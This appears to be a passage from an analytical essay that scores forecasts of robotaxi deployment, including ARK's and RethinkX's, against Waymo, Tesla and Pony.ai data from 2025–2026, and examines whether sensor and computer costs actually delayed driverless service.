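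Growth slowed instead. Sataua reported that in mid-November Waymo was still saying "more than half a million". FutureSearch, a forecasting site, estimated the real number at between 550,000 and 700,000 and thought the target very unlikely to be met.

Public data allow a rough check. Hubbard, using figures from California's regulator, found 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, reproduces a Bloomberg breakdown of at least 3,800 Waymo cars nationwide, with at least 2,100 in the San Francisco and Los Angeles areas. Waymo therefore gave about 650,000 rides a week nationwide if the cars elsewhere were as busy as the Californian ones, or about 500,000 if they were half as busy, both well short of a million.

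Herger's estimate shows how easily this calculation goes wrong. He arrived at around 4 million rides a month, or more than 900,000 a week, which would have put Waymo close to its target. He took 1.4 million monthly rides as the figure for the San Francisco Bay Area alone and scaled it up by fleet size. But California's regulator counted only slightly more than 1.4 million in the whole state, so his starting figure was almost certainly the state total.

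Waymo reported more than 4 million miles a week in mid-2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives 50 million a quarter, which fits. FutureSearch puts the figure at 6 million a week by 24 November, which would be a rise of about half since the second quarter. That is possible, but Waymo's Californian mileage rose by only 18 per cent in the third quarter and the company stopped its freeway rides in November, so "four to six million" is the safer entry.

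Deployment can also appear to grow when measured in miles but shrink when measured in rides. In that third quarter, Waymo's mileage rose by 18 per cent while its Californian rides fell by 3 per cent. Hubbard found that 47.9 per cent of the miles had no rider aboard, up from 41.1 per cent a quarter earlier. He suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that cars were driving in new areas before service opened there.

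Area is an even worse measure, because a company can draw a large zone around a handful of cars. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, put Tesla's robotaxi zone in Houston at about 250 square miles in October 2026. Waymo covered about 50 square miles of the same city in September, with more than 50 cars. Tesla's zone was about five times larger, but the scale of its service is unknown without a count of its rides or of its cars with nobody on board.

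The Chinese operators had reached a similar scale a year earlier. Baidu reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025, the level Waymo had announced that April. Pony.ai and WeRide each passed 1,000 robotaxis around the end of 2025. Their fleet totals are not strictly comparable with Waymo's because they can include cars that still carry staff. All three companies will have grown since, so these figures should not be compared directly with Waymo's for November 2026.

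### Shares of trips and miles

Whether a city has reached 1 per cent can depend on which total the share is measured against. In 2017 San Francisco's transport authority estimated that Uber and Lyft made about 170,000 trips inside the city on a typical weekday, 15 per cent of all vehicle trips there. That implies about 1.1 million vehicle trips a day, so 1 per cent is about 11,000 trips.

Waymo gave about 51,000 rides a day in California in September 2026. Allocating them in proportion to regional fleet size puts about 29,000 in the Bay Area. If even half of those stayed within San Francisco, Waymo had passed 1 per cent of the city's car trips. Nobody outside the company and the regulator can confirm this, because the number of trips in each district is withheld from the published data.

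Across the whole Bay Area, however, Waymo's 29,000 rides are about 0.13 per cent of daily trips on foot or by any vehicle. The total is more than 22 million trips a day, from about 7.5 million people making three each.

The national figure is far smaller. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, or 63 billion a week, and 1 per cent of the weekly total is 630 million. To reach that, Waymo would have to drive 100 to 160 times as much as it did in late 2026, or about seven doublings.

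The closest products to a driverless car that a person can buy do not meet the definition of driverless. Mercedes-Benz has sold a system in Germany since 2022 that drives by itself in some motorway traffic, but the owner has to take over when the car alerts them. A driverless car could in principle go on sale to the public before the milestone for national miles is reached, since a carmaker with a working system could sell it to millions of existing customers.

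### One forecast with five verdicts

Suppose that in 2013 a forecaster wrote, "Self-driving taxis will arrive in 2018." The forecast is invented, but its vagueness is typical.

| Milestone | Date reached | Verdict on "2018" |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration with no driver on board | 2015 | Three years late |
| Paid rides with a safety driver | 2018 | Right |
| Driverless service open to all | 2020 | Two years early |
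| 1,000 vehicles run by one operator | 2025 | Seven years early |
| 1% of national miles | After 2026 | At least nine years early |

The verdicts span at least twelve years, whereas a threefold error in the lidar price moved the crossing date by 3.3 years in the earlier calculation. A defender of the forecast can cite the second row and a critic can cite the last without either getting a fact wrong.

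The choice of city affects the forecast's error nearly as much as the choice of milestone. If deployment means a driverless service open to all, the forecast was two years too early for Phoenix, six for San Francisco and eight for Dallas. Waymo hopes to carry its first riders in Toronto in 2028.

### Recording first service and scale separately

The remedy is to keep two dates for each technology, one for first service and one for scale, and to score each forecast against the date it was about. Robotaxis reached first service in late 2020, when Waymo opened to everyone in the Phoenix suburbs. If scale means one operator running 1,000 vehicles, which is a low threshold, robotaxis reached it by May 2025, about four and a half years later. A forecast that robotaxis would replace private cars should be scored against a much higher threshold, such as 1 per cent of national miles. Averaging the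 two dates would give roughly the start of 2023, when neither event happened.

The forecaster should fix the threshold for deployment before looking up the outcome. If a forecast's wording fits more than one milestone, the fair course is to score the forecast against both the earliest and the latest, and report both scores. A milestone that nobody has reached belongs in the record as "after 2026", because leaving it out would remove the worst misses and make the method look more accurate.

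Each entry also needs an operating domain and, if the service stopped, an end date. Cruise's service lasted about 20 months. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in California in November 2025, paused them in May 2026, began bringing them back in late July and stopped them again in November. A forecaster checking whether robotaxis were operating on freeways would therefore have reached a different answer in October 2026 than in December.

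## Scoring the forecasts that relied on cost curves

We score forecasts of first service against late 2020, when Waymo opened its service to everyone in the Phoenix suburbs. We score forecasts of scale on whatever quantity the forecaster named, such as miles driven or share of travel. We call a forecast "early" if the date it predicted came before the event, and we express errors in quantities as ratios.

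### ARK Invest's forecast of October 2017

Keeney of ARK forecast in a single document that autonomous taxis would be commercially available in 2019 and would charge $0.35 a mile in 2020. About five years after launch, they would be driving more than 100 billion miles a year in the United States.

Keeney based the launch date on the trend in disengagements, the moments in testing when a human takes over. Google's cars averaged about 5,000 miles between safety-critical disengagements in 2016, three times as far as in 2015. Keeney's threshold for a commercial service was 50,000 miles, roughly the distance a private car travels between breakdowns. If the distance between disengagements triples every year, a tenfold improvement takes 2.1 years. Keeney allowed for some slowing and arrived at 2019.

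That bar was a weak point, because a failure of the driving system can kill a passenger rather than just strand them, as a breakdown does. On the same trend, a bar of 500,000 miles would have moved the forecast launch to 2021 or later. Waymo launched in Phoenix while its reported figure for California was still below 50,000 miles.

*What If Autonomous Taxis Arrive Late…?* (Keeney, 2017), published two days later, also supported the 2019 date with company plans. Baidu and the start-up nuTonomy were aiming for 2018, and Tesla said its newest cars would become fully autonomous within two years. Neither the disengagement trend nor these plans concerned sensor prices. The date was about one year early, a good result for a forecast of this kind.

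The fare forecast did much worse. Waymo doesn't publish an average fare per mile, but it can be roughly estimated from revenue. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), put that revenue at about $350 million a year, or $6.7 million a week. Waymo's weekly rides rose from 250,000 in April 2025 to 500,000 in March 2026, so the average ride brought in between $13 and $27. Californian rides averaged 4.25 miles in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hubbard, which makes the fare roughly $3.20 to $6.30 a mile. Obi, an app that compares ride prices, found an average Waymo quote of just under $20 in San Francisco in late 2025, about $2 more than Uber's.

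ARK's $0.35 forecast was therefore too low by a factor of 9 to 18, or 7 to 14 after adjusting for inflation since 2017. Part of the gap may reflect profit or scarcity pricing rather than the cost of providing the ride. But Keeney also expected robotaxi platforms to become regional monopolies, and a monopolist has little reason to pass its savings on to riders.

The mileage forecast depended on the fare. ARK estimated that miles driven in Uber cars rose eightfold when Uber cut its San Francisco prices by 58 per cent in 2014. Keeney applied that response to a 93 per cent fall in the price of a taxi ride, counting the nuisance of hailing a cab as part of the price. Keeney therefore forecast that demand would rise thirtyfold, from 3.5 billion taxi miles a year to 108 billion, and allowed five years for companies to validate their systems in new places and build up fleets.

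The comparison with Uber overstated the effect of price on demand, because Uber was also adding drivers and winning customers in 2014 for reasons other than price. More importantly, the expected price cut has not happened. Waymo charges about as much as Uber, so ARK's method would predict no surge in demand.

At 4 to 6 million miles a week, Waymo drives 0.2 to 0.3 billion miles a year. ARK's forecast of 100 billion was 320 to 480 times too high. The late launch doesn't explain the error, because the five years after the actual launch ended in late 2025.

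Keeney also forecast that the sensors and computer would cost $1,000 to $2,000 by the time robotaxis launched, down from $10,000 to $20,000 in 2017. In 2024, the outside estimate for the sensors alone on Waymo's fifth-generation car was still $12,700, or 6 to 13 times Keeney's forecast for the sensors and computer together. Tesla's eight cameras cost an estimated $400, less than Keeney forecast.

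In 2018 ARK Invest repeated an earlier forecast that robotaxis would drive 0.1 per cent of American miles by 2020, and thought that Waymo alone might do twice as well in urban areas. Waymo had a contract for up to 62,500 Chrysler minivans and a deal for 20,000 Jaguars, which ARK counted as a future fleet of 80,000. Eight years later Waymo had about 4,500 vehicles. The minivan contract was an option to buy, and counting it as a fleet is the same error as recording Quanergy's $250 lidar as a price someone had paid.

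### RethinkX and the end of car ownership

Arbib and Seba made the most extreme forecast of the period in May 2017, when they predicted that fleets of autonomous electric cars would provide 95 per cent of American passenger miles by 2030, within ten years of regulatory approval.

Their starting date was 2021. An endnote calls that year "in line with" plans announced by Ford, BMW, Toyota, Audi and Nissan, and lists more optimistic dates from Tesla, General Motors and Johnson and Walker, but it cites no cost curve. None of the five carmakers launched a driverless car by 2021. The date looks accurate only because of Waymo, which the endnote doesn't mention.

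Even that credit depends on reading the forecast loosely. Arbib and Seba defined an autonomous vehicle as one that never needs human intervention and can drive anywhere. They dated the start from its approval "for widespread use on public roads". Regulators had approved no such vehicle by late 2026, so by that standard the forecast was at least five years early.

Arbib and Seba then used costs to predict how fast the change would go. They expected a ride to cost 16 cents a mile in 2021, against 65 cents for a new petrol car, because each vehicle would last 500,000 miles and work ten times as many hours as a private one. Companies competing for market share would set fares close to cost, and households would save so much that they would sell their cars. Arbib and Seba wrote that every tenfold cost difference they knew of had disrupted its market.

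The actual fare of $3.20 to $6.30 a mile is 20 to 40 times the forecast. Sensitivity tests of the forecast varied vehicle life, maintenance, interest rates and platform fees, and gave results from 6.8 to 24.5 cents a mile. Even the lowest estimate of the real fare is 13 times the top of that range. All the tests assumed that several companies would compete on price in every city.

The 2030 deadline has not arrived, but an intermediate forecast can already be scored. In another endnote, Arbib and Seba expected mainstream buyers to stop buying new combustion cars from 2024. According to figures Brooks collected, battery-electric cars made up between 7.3 and 8.9 per cent of American sales in each quarter of that year, so more than nine in ten new cars still had a combustion engine.

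Robotaxis' share of miles would have to double around 13 times to go from about 0.01 per cent to 95 per cent. To get there by the end of 2030, robotaxi travel would have to double about every three and a half months. Waymo's rides doubled about every six and a half months during their fastest recent growth, and even at that pace robotaxis would not reach 95 per cent until 2034. Arbib and Seba drew their adoption curve partly from products such as the smartphone, which they expected to reach nearly everyone within 13 years. Unlike a phone maker, which can sell the same model everywhere at once, a robotaxi company opens city by city.

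The phrase "within ten years of regulatory approval" also makes the forecast hard to prove wrong, because the deadline can keep moving until people agree that approval has happened. Anyone recording a conditional forecast should write down which event starts the countdown and who decides whether it has occurred.

### Computing power and yearly price declines

Forecasters had extrapolated from computers to driving long before lidar was for sale. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil projected that the price of a calculation would keep falling exponentially, and he used that projection to date what machines would be able to do. He predicted that by 2009 drivers would sit back on long trips while the car followed sensors in an intelligent highway, and that by 2019 most roads would have automated driving systems.

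No country had built such a highway network by 2009. Measured against Waymo's launch instead, Kurzweil's first date was 11 years early and his second at least seven. In a 2010 review of his predictions, Kurzweil marked the one about self-driving cars as wrong, though he pointed out that Google was already demonstrating one.

Computer hardware also improved more slowly than Kurzweil expected. He predicted that by 2019, $1,000 would buy about 20 quadrillion calculations a second, enough by his estimate to match a human brain. A graphics card at around that price could do roughly 13 trillion a second in ordinary arithmetic, and perhaps ten times that in the low-precision arithmetic used for AI. His driving forecast therefore relied on computers that came later than he expected, and he also had no way of knowing how much computing a car would need.

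Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, reasoned in a similar way. He estimated the computing power of animal nervous systems and expected robots to match each animal when processors of that power became cheap. So in 1999 he forecast that general-purpose mobile robots, with about the intelligence of a lizard, would be doing household chores by 2010. Robot vacuum cleaners were on sale by then, but each did only one job. The table below omits Moravec's forecast because it doesn't concern cars.

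Academic models made the role of price explicit. *Forecasting Americans' long-term adoption of connected and autonomous vehicle technologies* (Prateek Bansal and Kara Kockelman, 2017) used a survey of 2,167 Americans to simulate which households would buy a self-driving car each year up to 2045. In the simulation, 24.8 per cent of privately owned cars would be fully self-driving by 2045 if the technology became 5 per cent cheaper every year and people's willingness to pay stayed the same. The share was 87.2 per cent if prices fell by 10 per cent a year and willingness to pay rose by 10 per cent a year.

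Most of the change in the second scenario comes from buyers' rising willingness to pay, rather than from the faster fall in price. Over 30 years, the faster decline brings the technology to about a fifth of the price it would reach under the slower one, while a 10 per cent yearly rise in willingness to pay multiplies what people will spend by 17. It is too early to score either scenario, and a model of who will buy the car can't be used to predict when it will go on sale.

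### Forecasters who used other reasoning

Brooks, the best-known sceptic, published dated predictions on 1 January 2018, based on four decades of watching robots move from laboratories into products, and has scored them every year since. Most take the form "not earlier than". His forecast for driverless taxis was far less accurate than ARK's. He expected no major American city to have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By his own account, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this" eight years before that date. If the Phoenix suburbs count as a major city, the error is about 12 years.

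Brooks argues in his defence that Waymo's cars still rely on remote staff and so are not what anyone was promised in 2017. He writes that the cars are believed to get help every few miles, but the Californian figures in Hubbard show 4.9 remote assistance stops per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles. Those figures may leave out help given while a car keeps moving. Even so, it is hard to see them as evidence that a person is driving.

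Brooks did better at forecasting how the service would spread. He expected simpler driverless taxis, with fixed pick-up points, in ten major cities no earlier than 2025 and in 50 of the 100 biggest no earlier than 2028. In January 2026, he noted that Waymo had promised to double from five cities to ten that year. Waymo reached its tenth city in the first half of the year and, according to Herger, was in 13 metropolitan areas by 1 September. It would still need to almost quadruple that number before 2028 to prove the second forecast wrong.

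Brooks also made a cost argument. He thought the ten-city date would depend on sensors becoming cheap enough that an owner could sometimes switch them off and use the car with a human driver. Waymo reached ten cities with cars used only as robotaxis, so this condition turned out to be unnecessary.

A "not earlier than" forecast fails only if the event happens before the stated date, and the scorer should allow for this advantage. A forecaster who wrote "not earlier than 2025" for everything would have a good record without predicting when anything would happen.

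At a London event in 2013, someone asked Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur who had advised Google's car project, when robotaxis would arrive in the city. He jokingly gave an exact date, 22 June 2026. Shortly before that date, he wrote in *On Making an impossibly accurate prediction on robocars* that three companies were waiting for regulators to let them deploy in London, and called his answer almost dead on. He had predicted remarkably well when the companies would be ready, but his date was still unproven as a forecast of first service because none of the three had opened yet.

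Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet at even odds in 2016 that self-driving ride services would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. He then made about a dozen similar bets, and wrote on the forum LessWrong in 2023 that he had lost them. His date was nearly three years too early. The bets all depended on much the same event, so they count as one wrong forecast.

Todd Litman of the Victoria Transport Policy Institute, a Canadian research group, has a reputation for caution. He based his forecasts on how slowly earlier features, such as automatic transmissions and airbags, had spread through the car fleet. Even so, in early editions of *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions* he predicted that self-driving cars would account for 1 to 4 per cent of travel in the 2020s. In 2026, with three years of the decade left, their share was at most a hundredth of the low end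 of that range.

McKinsey wrote in 2016 that up to 15 per cent of new cars sold in 2030 could be fully autonomous if the technical and legal obstacles were overcome. It based its later estimates on surveys of industry executives and others in the field. Respondents to the survey published in January 2024 expected robotaxis at large scale by 2030, and their dates had slipped by two or three years since the 2021 survey. The surveys were about two years apart, so the expected dates were no closer than before.

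### The scores

| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Outcome by late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARK, 2017 | First service in 2019 | Late 2020 | About 1 year early |
| ARK, 2017 | Sensors and computer at $1,000–2,000 by launch | $12,700 for Waymo's sensors alone (2024 estimate) | 6–13 times too low |
| ARK, 2017 | $0.35 a mile in 2020 | About $3.20–6.30 | 9–18 times too low |
| ARK, 2017 | Over 100 billion US miles a year, 5 years after launch | 0.2–0.3 billion | 320–480 times too high |
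| ARK, 2018 | 0.1% of US miles by 2020 | About 0.01% | At least 6 years early |
| RethinkX, 2017 | Start in 2021 | First service in late 2020; no approval without limits | Right within a year, or at least 5 years early |
| RethinkX, 2017 | $0.16 a mile in 2021 | About $3.20–6.30 | 20–40 times too low |
| RethinkX, 2017 | 95% of US passenger miles by 2030 | About 0.01% | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Automated driving on most roads by 2019 | Not reached | At least 7 years early |
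| Bansal and Kockelman, 2017 | 25–87% of private cars by 2045 | None on sale | Not yet due |
| Christiano, 2016 | Ten US cities by July 2023 | First half of 2026 | Nearly 3 years early |
| Brooks, 2018 | Free choice of pick-up point, not before 2032 | 2024, by his own count | 8 years late |
| Brooks, 2018 | Ten cities, not before 2025 | First half of 2026 | Consistent |
| Litman, from 2013 | 1–4% of travel in the 2020s | About 0.01% | At least 100 times too high so far |

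ARK and RethinkX forecast the date of first service well, but a forecaster who ignored lidar prices and took the latest date among the company plans they cited would also have been within a year of Waymo's launch. The cost curves therefore did not make the predicted start date more accurate.

Cost curves did shape the forecasts of fares and of how fast travel would grow, and these are the ones that missed by factors of 10 to 500. Both firms inferred a very low fare from cheap hardware and high utilisation, then inferred enormous demand from that fare. When the fare did not fall, the demand forecasts lost their basis.

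Litman's score suggests that cost curves weren't the only source of error. He used no component prices and still greatly overestimated the scale of deployment, though he had assumed that people would be able to buy the cars themselves. Forecasters of several kinds seem to have expected a working service to spread much faster than it did. Brooks's explanation is that people treat research, hype, large-scale deployment and change in the wider economy as one process, when they move at different speeds.

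### Famous failures and lucky hits

Collections of bad forecasts make the field look worse than it was. Brooks reproduces 20 predictions that senior executives had made by 2017. The dates for 18 of them have passed, and by his reading none of those came true. The list is evidence about executives at the height of the excitement, when bold dates attracted money and press coverage. We can learn little from it about more careful forecasters, who got less attention.

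The same selection affects successful forecasts. People remember Templeton's joke because its date was close, and nobody would have looked up the talk if he had said 2019. A forecaster who publishes many dates can always point to one that was close.

One way to avoid selective quotation is to choose the document before looking at the outcomes and then score every dated claim in it. For ARK's 2017 paper, that yields one near hit and three large misses. ARK could be called one of the best or one of the worst forecasters of the decade, depending on whether someone quoted only its launch date or only its mileage forecast. The forecasts in the table were included because the forecasters were prominent or gave numbers, so the average error would not measure how well cost-curve forecasting works in general.

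### How ARK has revised its forecast

ARK has conceded part of the error. Its chief executive, Cathie Wood, said in early 2026 that "we were too aggressive on autonomous mobility" (Morningstar's *Cathie Wood*). She explained that Tesla had needed time to absorb recent advances in AI, that the technology now worked, and that regulation had to catch up. Texas fits this explanation poorly, because Waymo and Aurora were already operating there without drivers in 2025, while Tesla still kept an employee in the front seat of its Austin robotaxis.

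A year earlier, ARK had looked back at the carmakers that planned to launch by 2020 and found that only Waymo had done so, with its first commercial rides in 2018 (Investing.com's *Robotaxi market forecast to grow, ARK estimates $0.25 per mile cost* (2025)). Those rides had safety drivers, but if they count as the launch, ARK's own 2019 forecast was slightly late instead of a year early.

The fare forecast has become lower and harder to check. In 2017 it was $0.35 a mile for 2020. Keeney (2022), in *Autonomous Mobility*, forecast $0.25 for 2030. By 2026 the forecast was $0.25 "at scale", with no year attached, in both Keeney's talk *Autonomous Vehicles* and ARK Invest's *Tesla Discloses Robotaxi Roadmap For 2026, & More* (2026). It can't be tested until someone specifies what volume counts as "at scale".

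The forecast for the size of the market has hardly changed. In 2017 ARK expected robotaxis to bring in more than $10 trillion a year worldwide by the early 2030s. In 2026 Wood repeated the $10 trillion figure and put it five to ten years away, between 2031 and 2036. To reach it from Waymo's $350 million, revenue would have to double almost 15 times, or once every eight months for the full ten years. Including the Chinese operators would reduce the number of doublings by only one or two.

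ARK's shorter-term forecasts now rest mainly on Tesla. In February 2026, ARK wrote that at the current pace Tesla would pass Waymo's fleet of about 3,000 in roughly three months. Tesla had about 500 vehicles in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area and expected that number to double every month, which would bring it to 4,000 after three months. At the same rate, the fleet would have grown to more than 500,000 by the end of November, about 70 times the number of robotaxis worldwide in 2025.

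The starting figure was also weak. The same newsletter puts Tesla's robotaxi mileage at about 650,000 between late June and December 2025, or about 24,000 miles a week. Waymo was driving millions of miles a week at the time. Nobody can score ARK's three-month forecast because there is no public count of Tesla's driverless cars.

Wood and Keeney name different risks to the forecast, but both concern volume. Wood points to a severe recession, which would slow the production growth that ARK's Wright's law models depend on. Keeney thinks the biggest risk is that carmakers other than Tesla have not promised large fleets, so ARK is "taking a bit of a leap of faith". Such promises would be weak evidence anyway, since the fleet of 80,000 Waymo cars that ARK expected in 2018 did not materialize.

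At an event in May 2026, ARK's researchers predicted that robotaxis would be commonplace in major cities around the world by 2027 (Business Observer's *Big ideas percolate at St. Pete tech events*). No one can score this forecast without first setting a number for "commonplace".

Goldman Sachs' *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026) is easier to check. It forecasts about $415 billion of revenue in 2035, roughly one twenty-fourth of ARK's $10 trillion, and a global fleet that grows from roughly 7,000 vehicles in 2025 to about 6 million. Even this smaller forecast requires the fleet to almost double every year for ten years. At a constant growth rate, there would be about 14,000 commercial robotaxis at the end of 2026 and 27,000 at the end of 2027.

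## Checking whether hardware cost held deployment back

The cost-curve method assumes that expensive equipment kept driverless cars off the road. One way to test this is to estimate how much sooner the service would have opened if the sensors and computer had been free all along.

### Equipment and wages per mile

Keeney put the cost of Google's sensors and computer at roughly $150,000 a car in 2012. Over 300,000 miles, that comes to 50 cents a mile, while a $10,000 set would come to about 3 cents. A driver who costs $30 an hour and averages 15 miles an hour, including waits between rides, costs $2 a mile. Even the 2012 equipment would have saved $1.50 a mile if the car could have operated without a driver.

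A life of 300,000 miles is plausible for a busy robotaxi. In February 2026 Waymo had 3,000 cars driving over 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 69,000 miles a year for each car, so a car would reach 300,000 miles in a little over four years. Equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete sooner costs more per mile.

| Price of equipment | Over 100,000 miles | Over 300,000 miles | Over 500,000 miles |
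|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $1.50 | $0.50 | $0.30 |
| $40,000 | $0.40 | $0.13 | $0.08 |
| $10,000 | $0.10 | $0.03 | $0.02 |

The equipment costs less than the driver as long as its price is below

P = L × w / s

where L is the miles it lasts, w the driver's hourly cost and s the average speed. With the figures above, the limit is $600,000. If the driver costs $20 an hour and averages 25 miles an hour, and the equipment lasts only 100,000 miles, the limit falls to $80,000 and the 2012 equipment is too expensive. Interest matters less. Borrowing $150,000 at 10 per cent and repaying it evenly over five years adds about 12 cents a mile.

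The limit depends heavily on wages. At $5 an hour, an invented figure for a low-wage country, the driver costs 33 cents a mile, so the limit is $100,000 even for equipment that lasts 300,000 miles. Hardware prices should therefore matter more to robotaxi companies in China than to those in California.

ARK reached a similar conclusion about American costs. Keeney repeated in 2017 that a robotaxi with a $150,000 system would be profitable if the technology were ready, and put the price at about 70 cents a mile. That figure looks too low, because equipment at 50 cents a mile would leave only 20 cents for the car, energy, insurance, repairs and other costs. But even at three times that price, a robotaxi would have undercut both the average taxi, which ARK put at $3.50 a mile, and an Uber in San Francisco, at $2.86. On these figures, the hardware was already cheap enough in 2017, yet Waymo took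 another three years to open a driverless service to everyone.

### Whether free equipment would have speeded up testing

Cheap hardware could have helped indirectly, by letting companies run more test cars and find problems sooner. Each test car carried a safety driver, so a mile of testing cost $2 in wages plus 50 cents for the 2012 equipment. Free equipment would have cut that by 20 per cent. If progress depended only on test miles, and the whole budget went on running the cars, the work done in the eight years from 2012 to 2020 would have taken 6.4 years.

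A gain of 1.6 years is not trivial, and it would be about three and a half years if each set of equipment lasted only 100,000 test miles. But both figures overstate the gain, because they leave out engineers' pay and assume the equipment stayed at its 2012 price. Keeney's estimate of the equipment's price in 2017 was $10,000 to $20,000. Making it free would then have saved at most about 3 per cent of the cost of a test car that ran for 300,000 miles.

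The total bill was also not large for a company like Alphabet. Equipping 1,000 cars at $150,000 each costs $150 million. Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and several smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $158 million a week. A start-up with $50 million in the bank would have found the equipment much harder to afford.

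### Waymo and Tesla

Sensor prices did not determine whether Waymo or Tesla offered driverless rides first. Waymo was selling them more than five years before Tesla took the employee out of some of its Austin cars, even though Tesla's sensors cost an estimated $400 a car, against $12,700 for those on Waymo's Jaguar. Waymo's whole kit probably cost much more than that. New Mobility News' *Waymo scales up its driverless cars with cheaper hardware* (2026) reports that Waymo puts its sixth-generation hardware at under $20,000 a vehicle, less than half the cost of the earlier set. If the new figure is close to $20,000, the old one was at least $40,000.

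The two companies differ in much more than sensors. Google had been working on driverless cars for years before Tesla sold any driver assistance. Waymo also chose an easier operating domain. According to Contrary Research, it sends cars with safety drivers to map each new city, which can take months, and then keeps the maps up to date. Tesla wanted software that could drive anywhere without such maps, and developed it in cars that customers were driving themselves. Waymo calls Tesla's approach a "false summit" (Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*), but as a competitor it is not a neutral source.

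Cost may also have delayed Tesla by shaping its design. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, rejected lidar partly because it was too expensive for cars sold to the public. If cameras alone take longer to make safe, the high price of lidar in the 2010s led Tesla to choose a slower approach. This is the best cost-based explanation of Tesla's late start, but Musk also argued that cameras were enough because people drive with their eyes. Tesla still left lidar out after its price had fallen to a few hundred dollars, which MacroPolo attributes to Musk's view that lidar makes the system more complicated for too little gain.

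Waymo deployed driverless cars before Tesla even though its sensors were more expensive. This comparison doesn't show that a driverless car needs lidar.

### Cheap lidar in cars that still need a driver

Chinese carmakers fit cheap lidar to large numbers of ordinary cars, but the owners still have to drive, or at least be ready to take over. Baidu's robotaxis also use cheap lidar and run with nobody at the wheel, so the price of lidar can't explain the difference.

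Several other differences might explain why robotaxis became driverless before private cars did. A robotaxi has sensors covering every side, while many private cars have a single lidar facing forwards. The robotaxi also stays inside a mapped district and can call on remote staff. A private owner expects the car to work on any road in the country, and the carmaker would have to accept responsibility for what it does there. Removing a taxi's driver saves wages on every mile, but private owners aren't paid to drive, so a carmaker has to persuade them to pay for convenience.

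That last difference weakens the comparison as evidence about technology, because some carmakers may have decided that a driverless private car wasn't worth the trouble, even if they could have built one for a limited area. Still, cheap lidar had not been enough to make these cars driverless.

### Where cheaper hardware did matter

Component prices had a much larger effect on driver assistance. A private car driven 13,500 miles a year, the American average that Keeney used, takes about 11 years to reach 150,000 miles. Over that distance, a $150,000 system would add $1 a mile, more than the 70 cents a mile it costs to own and run the entire car. When lidar costs $200 to $1,000 a car, carmakers can sell it as an option. Several simpler features, including automatic emergency braking and lane departure warning, had already spread this way, reaching 90 per cent of the new-car market in 2023,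 according to Contrary Research.

Vehicle prices also affect how fast a robotaxi company can expand. The Next Web reported a Morgan Stanley estimate that Waymo's new car, the Ojai, costs roughly $125,000, compared with $200,000 for the Jaguar. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026. If it spent all of that on cars, it could buy 80,000 Jaguars or 128,000 Ojais.

However, sensors and computers account for perhaps $20,000 of the $75,000 saving, so a forecaster who followed only lidar and chip prices would have missed most of it. About $37,000 comes from the cheaper base vehicle, since the unmodified Jaguar cost $75,000 and the unmodified Ojai reportedly costs $38,000. The remaining $18,000 or so presumably comes from cheaper assembly and other items.

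The Chinese company Pony.ai is the clearest case of cheaper hardware helping a fleet grow. The parts for the driving system on its seventh-generation robotaxi cost 70 per cent less than before, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026). In November 2025 the company announced, based on a two-week average, that these cars were covering their own costs across Guangzhou, with each averaging 23 orders a day (*PONY AI Inc. Realized Gen-7 Robotaxi city-wide UE Breakeven* (2025)). They later covered their costs in Shenzhen too, and the fleet grew from 961 vehicles in November 2025 to 2,768 by the end of September 2026.

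The timing fits a cost explanation, but Pony.ai also raised more than $800 million in Hong Kong that November and gained permission to operate in more districts. Partners also now pay for some of the cars. 每经网's *小马智行三季度Robotaxi收入占比首度逼近四成，经营杠杆效应逐步显现* (2026) explains that under this arrangement Pony.ai supplies the vehicle, a ride-hailing platform finds the passengers and a local firm maintains the fleet. Vehicle prices matter directly to those partners, who will buy more cars only if the first ones recover their purchase price.

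### Argo and Cruise

Two large closures may be weaker evidence that cost held deployment back than they first appear. Ford and Volkswagen shut their joint venture Argo AI in October 2022, before it opened a driverless service to the public. Ford concluded that profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off and moved money into driver assistance. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. By then Cruise had also lost its California permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

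Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023. Even if each had carried $150,000 of equipment, the equipment would have cost about $143 million in total, less than 2 per cent of the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the company. Most of the money went on developing and running the system, so even free sensors would have saved little of it. Cheaper cars would, however, have improved the prospect of earning it back.

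"Too expensive" in a closure announcement can refer to engineers' salaries as well as parts. Salaries don't fall when components get cheaper, and each year of delay in making the system reliable adds another year of them.

### Running costs outside the curve

Removing the driver also creates work for other people, and cost models often leave some of it out. Lux Research's *The Economics of Robotaxis* (2022) excluded research and development, marketing and customer support because they were hard to estimate. ARK's list included insurance, maintenance, parking and an unspecified operating cost for the autonomous system, but had no separate entries for cleaning, mapping or remote staff.

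Waymo has published enough to estimate the cost of remote assistance. It had about 70 people on duty at any time in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. Half were in the Philippines and half in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week. Over 4 million miles a week, that costs 6 cents a mile at $20 an hour and 9 cents at $30. Driving the same distance at 15 miles an hour would take about 23 times as many hours. But remote assistance still costs two or three times as much per mile as a $10,000 set of sensors and computers.

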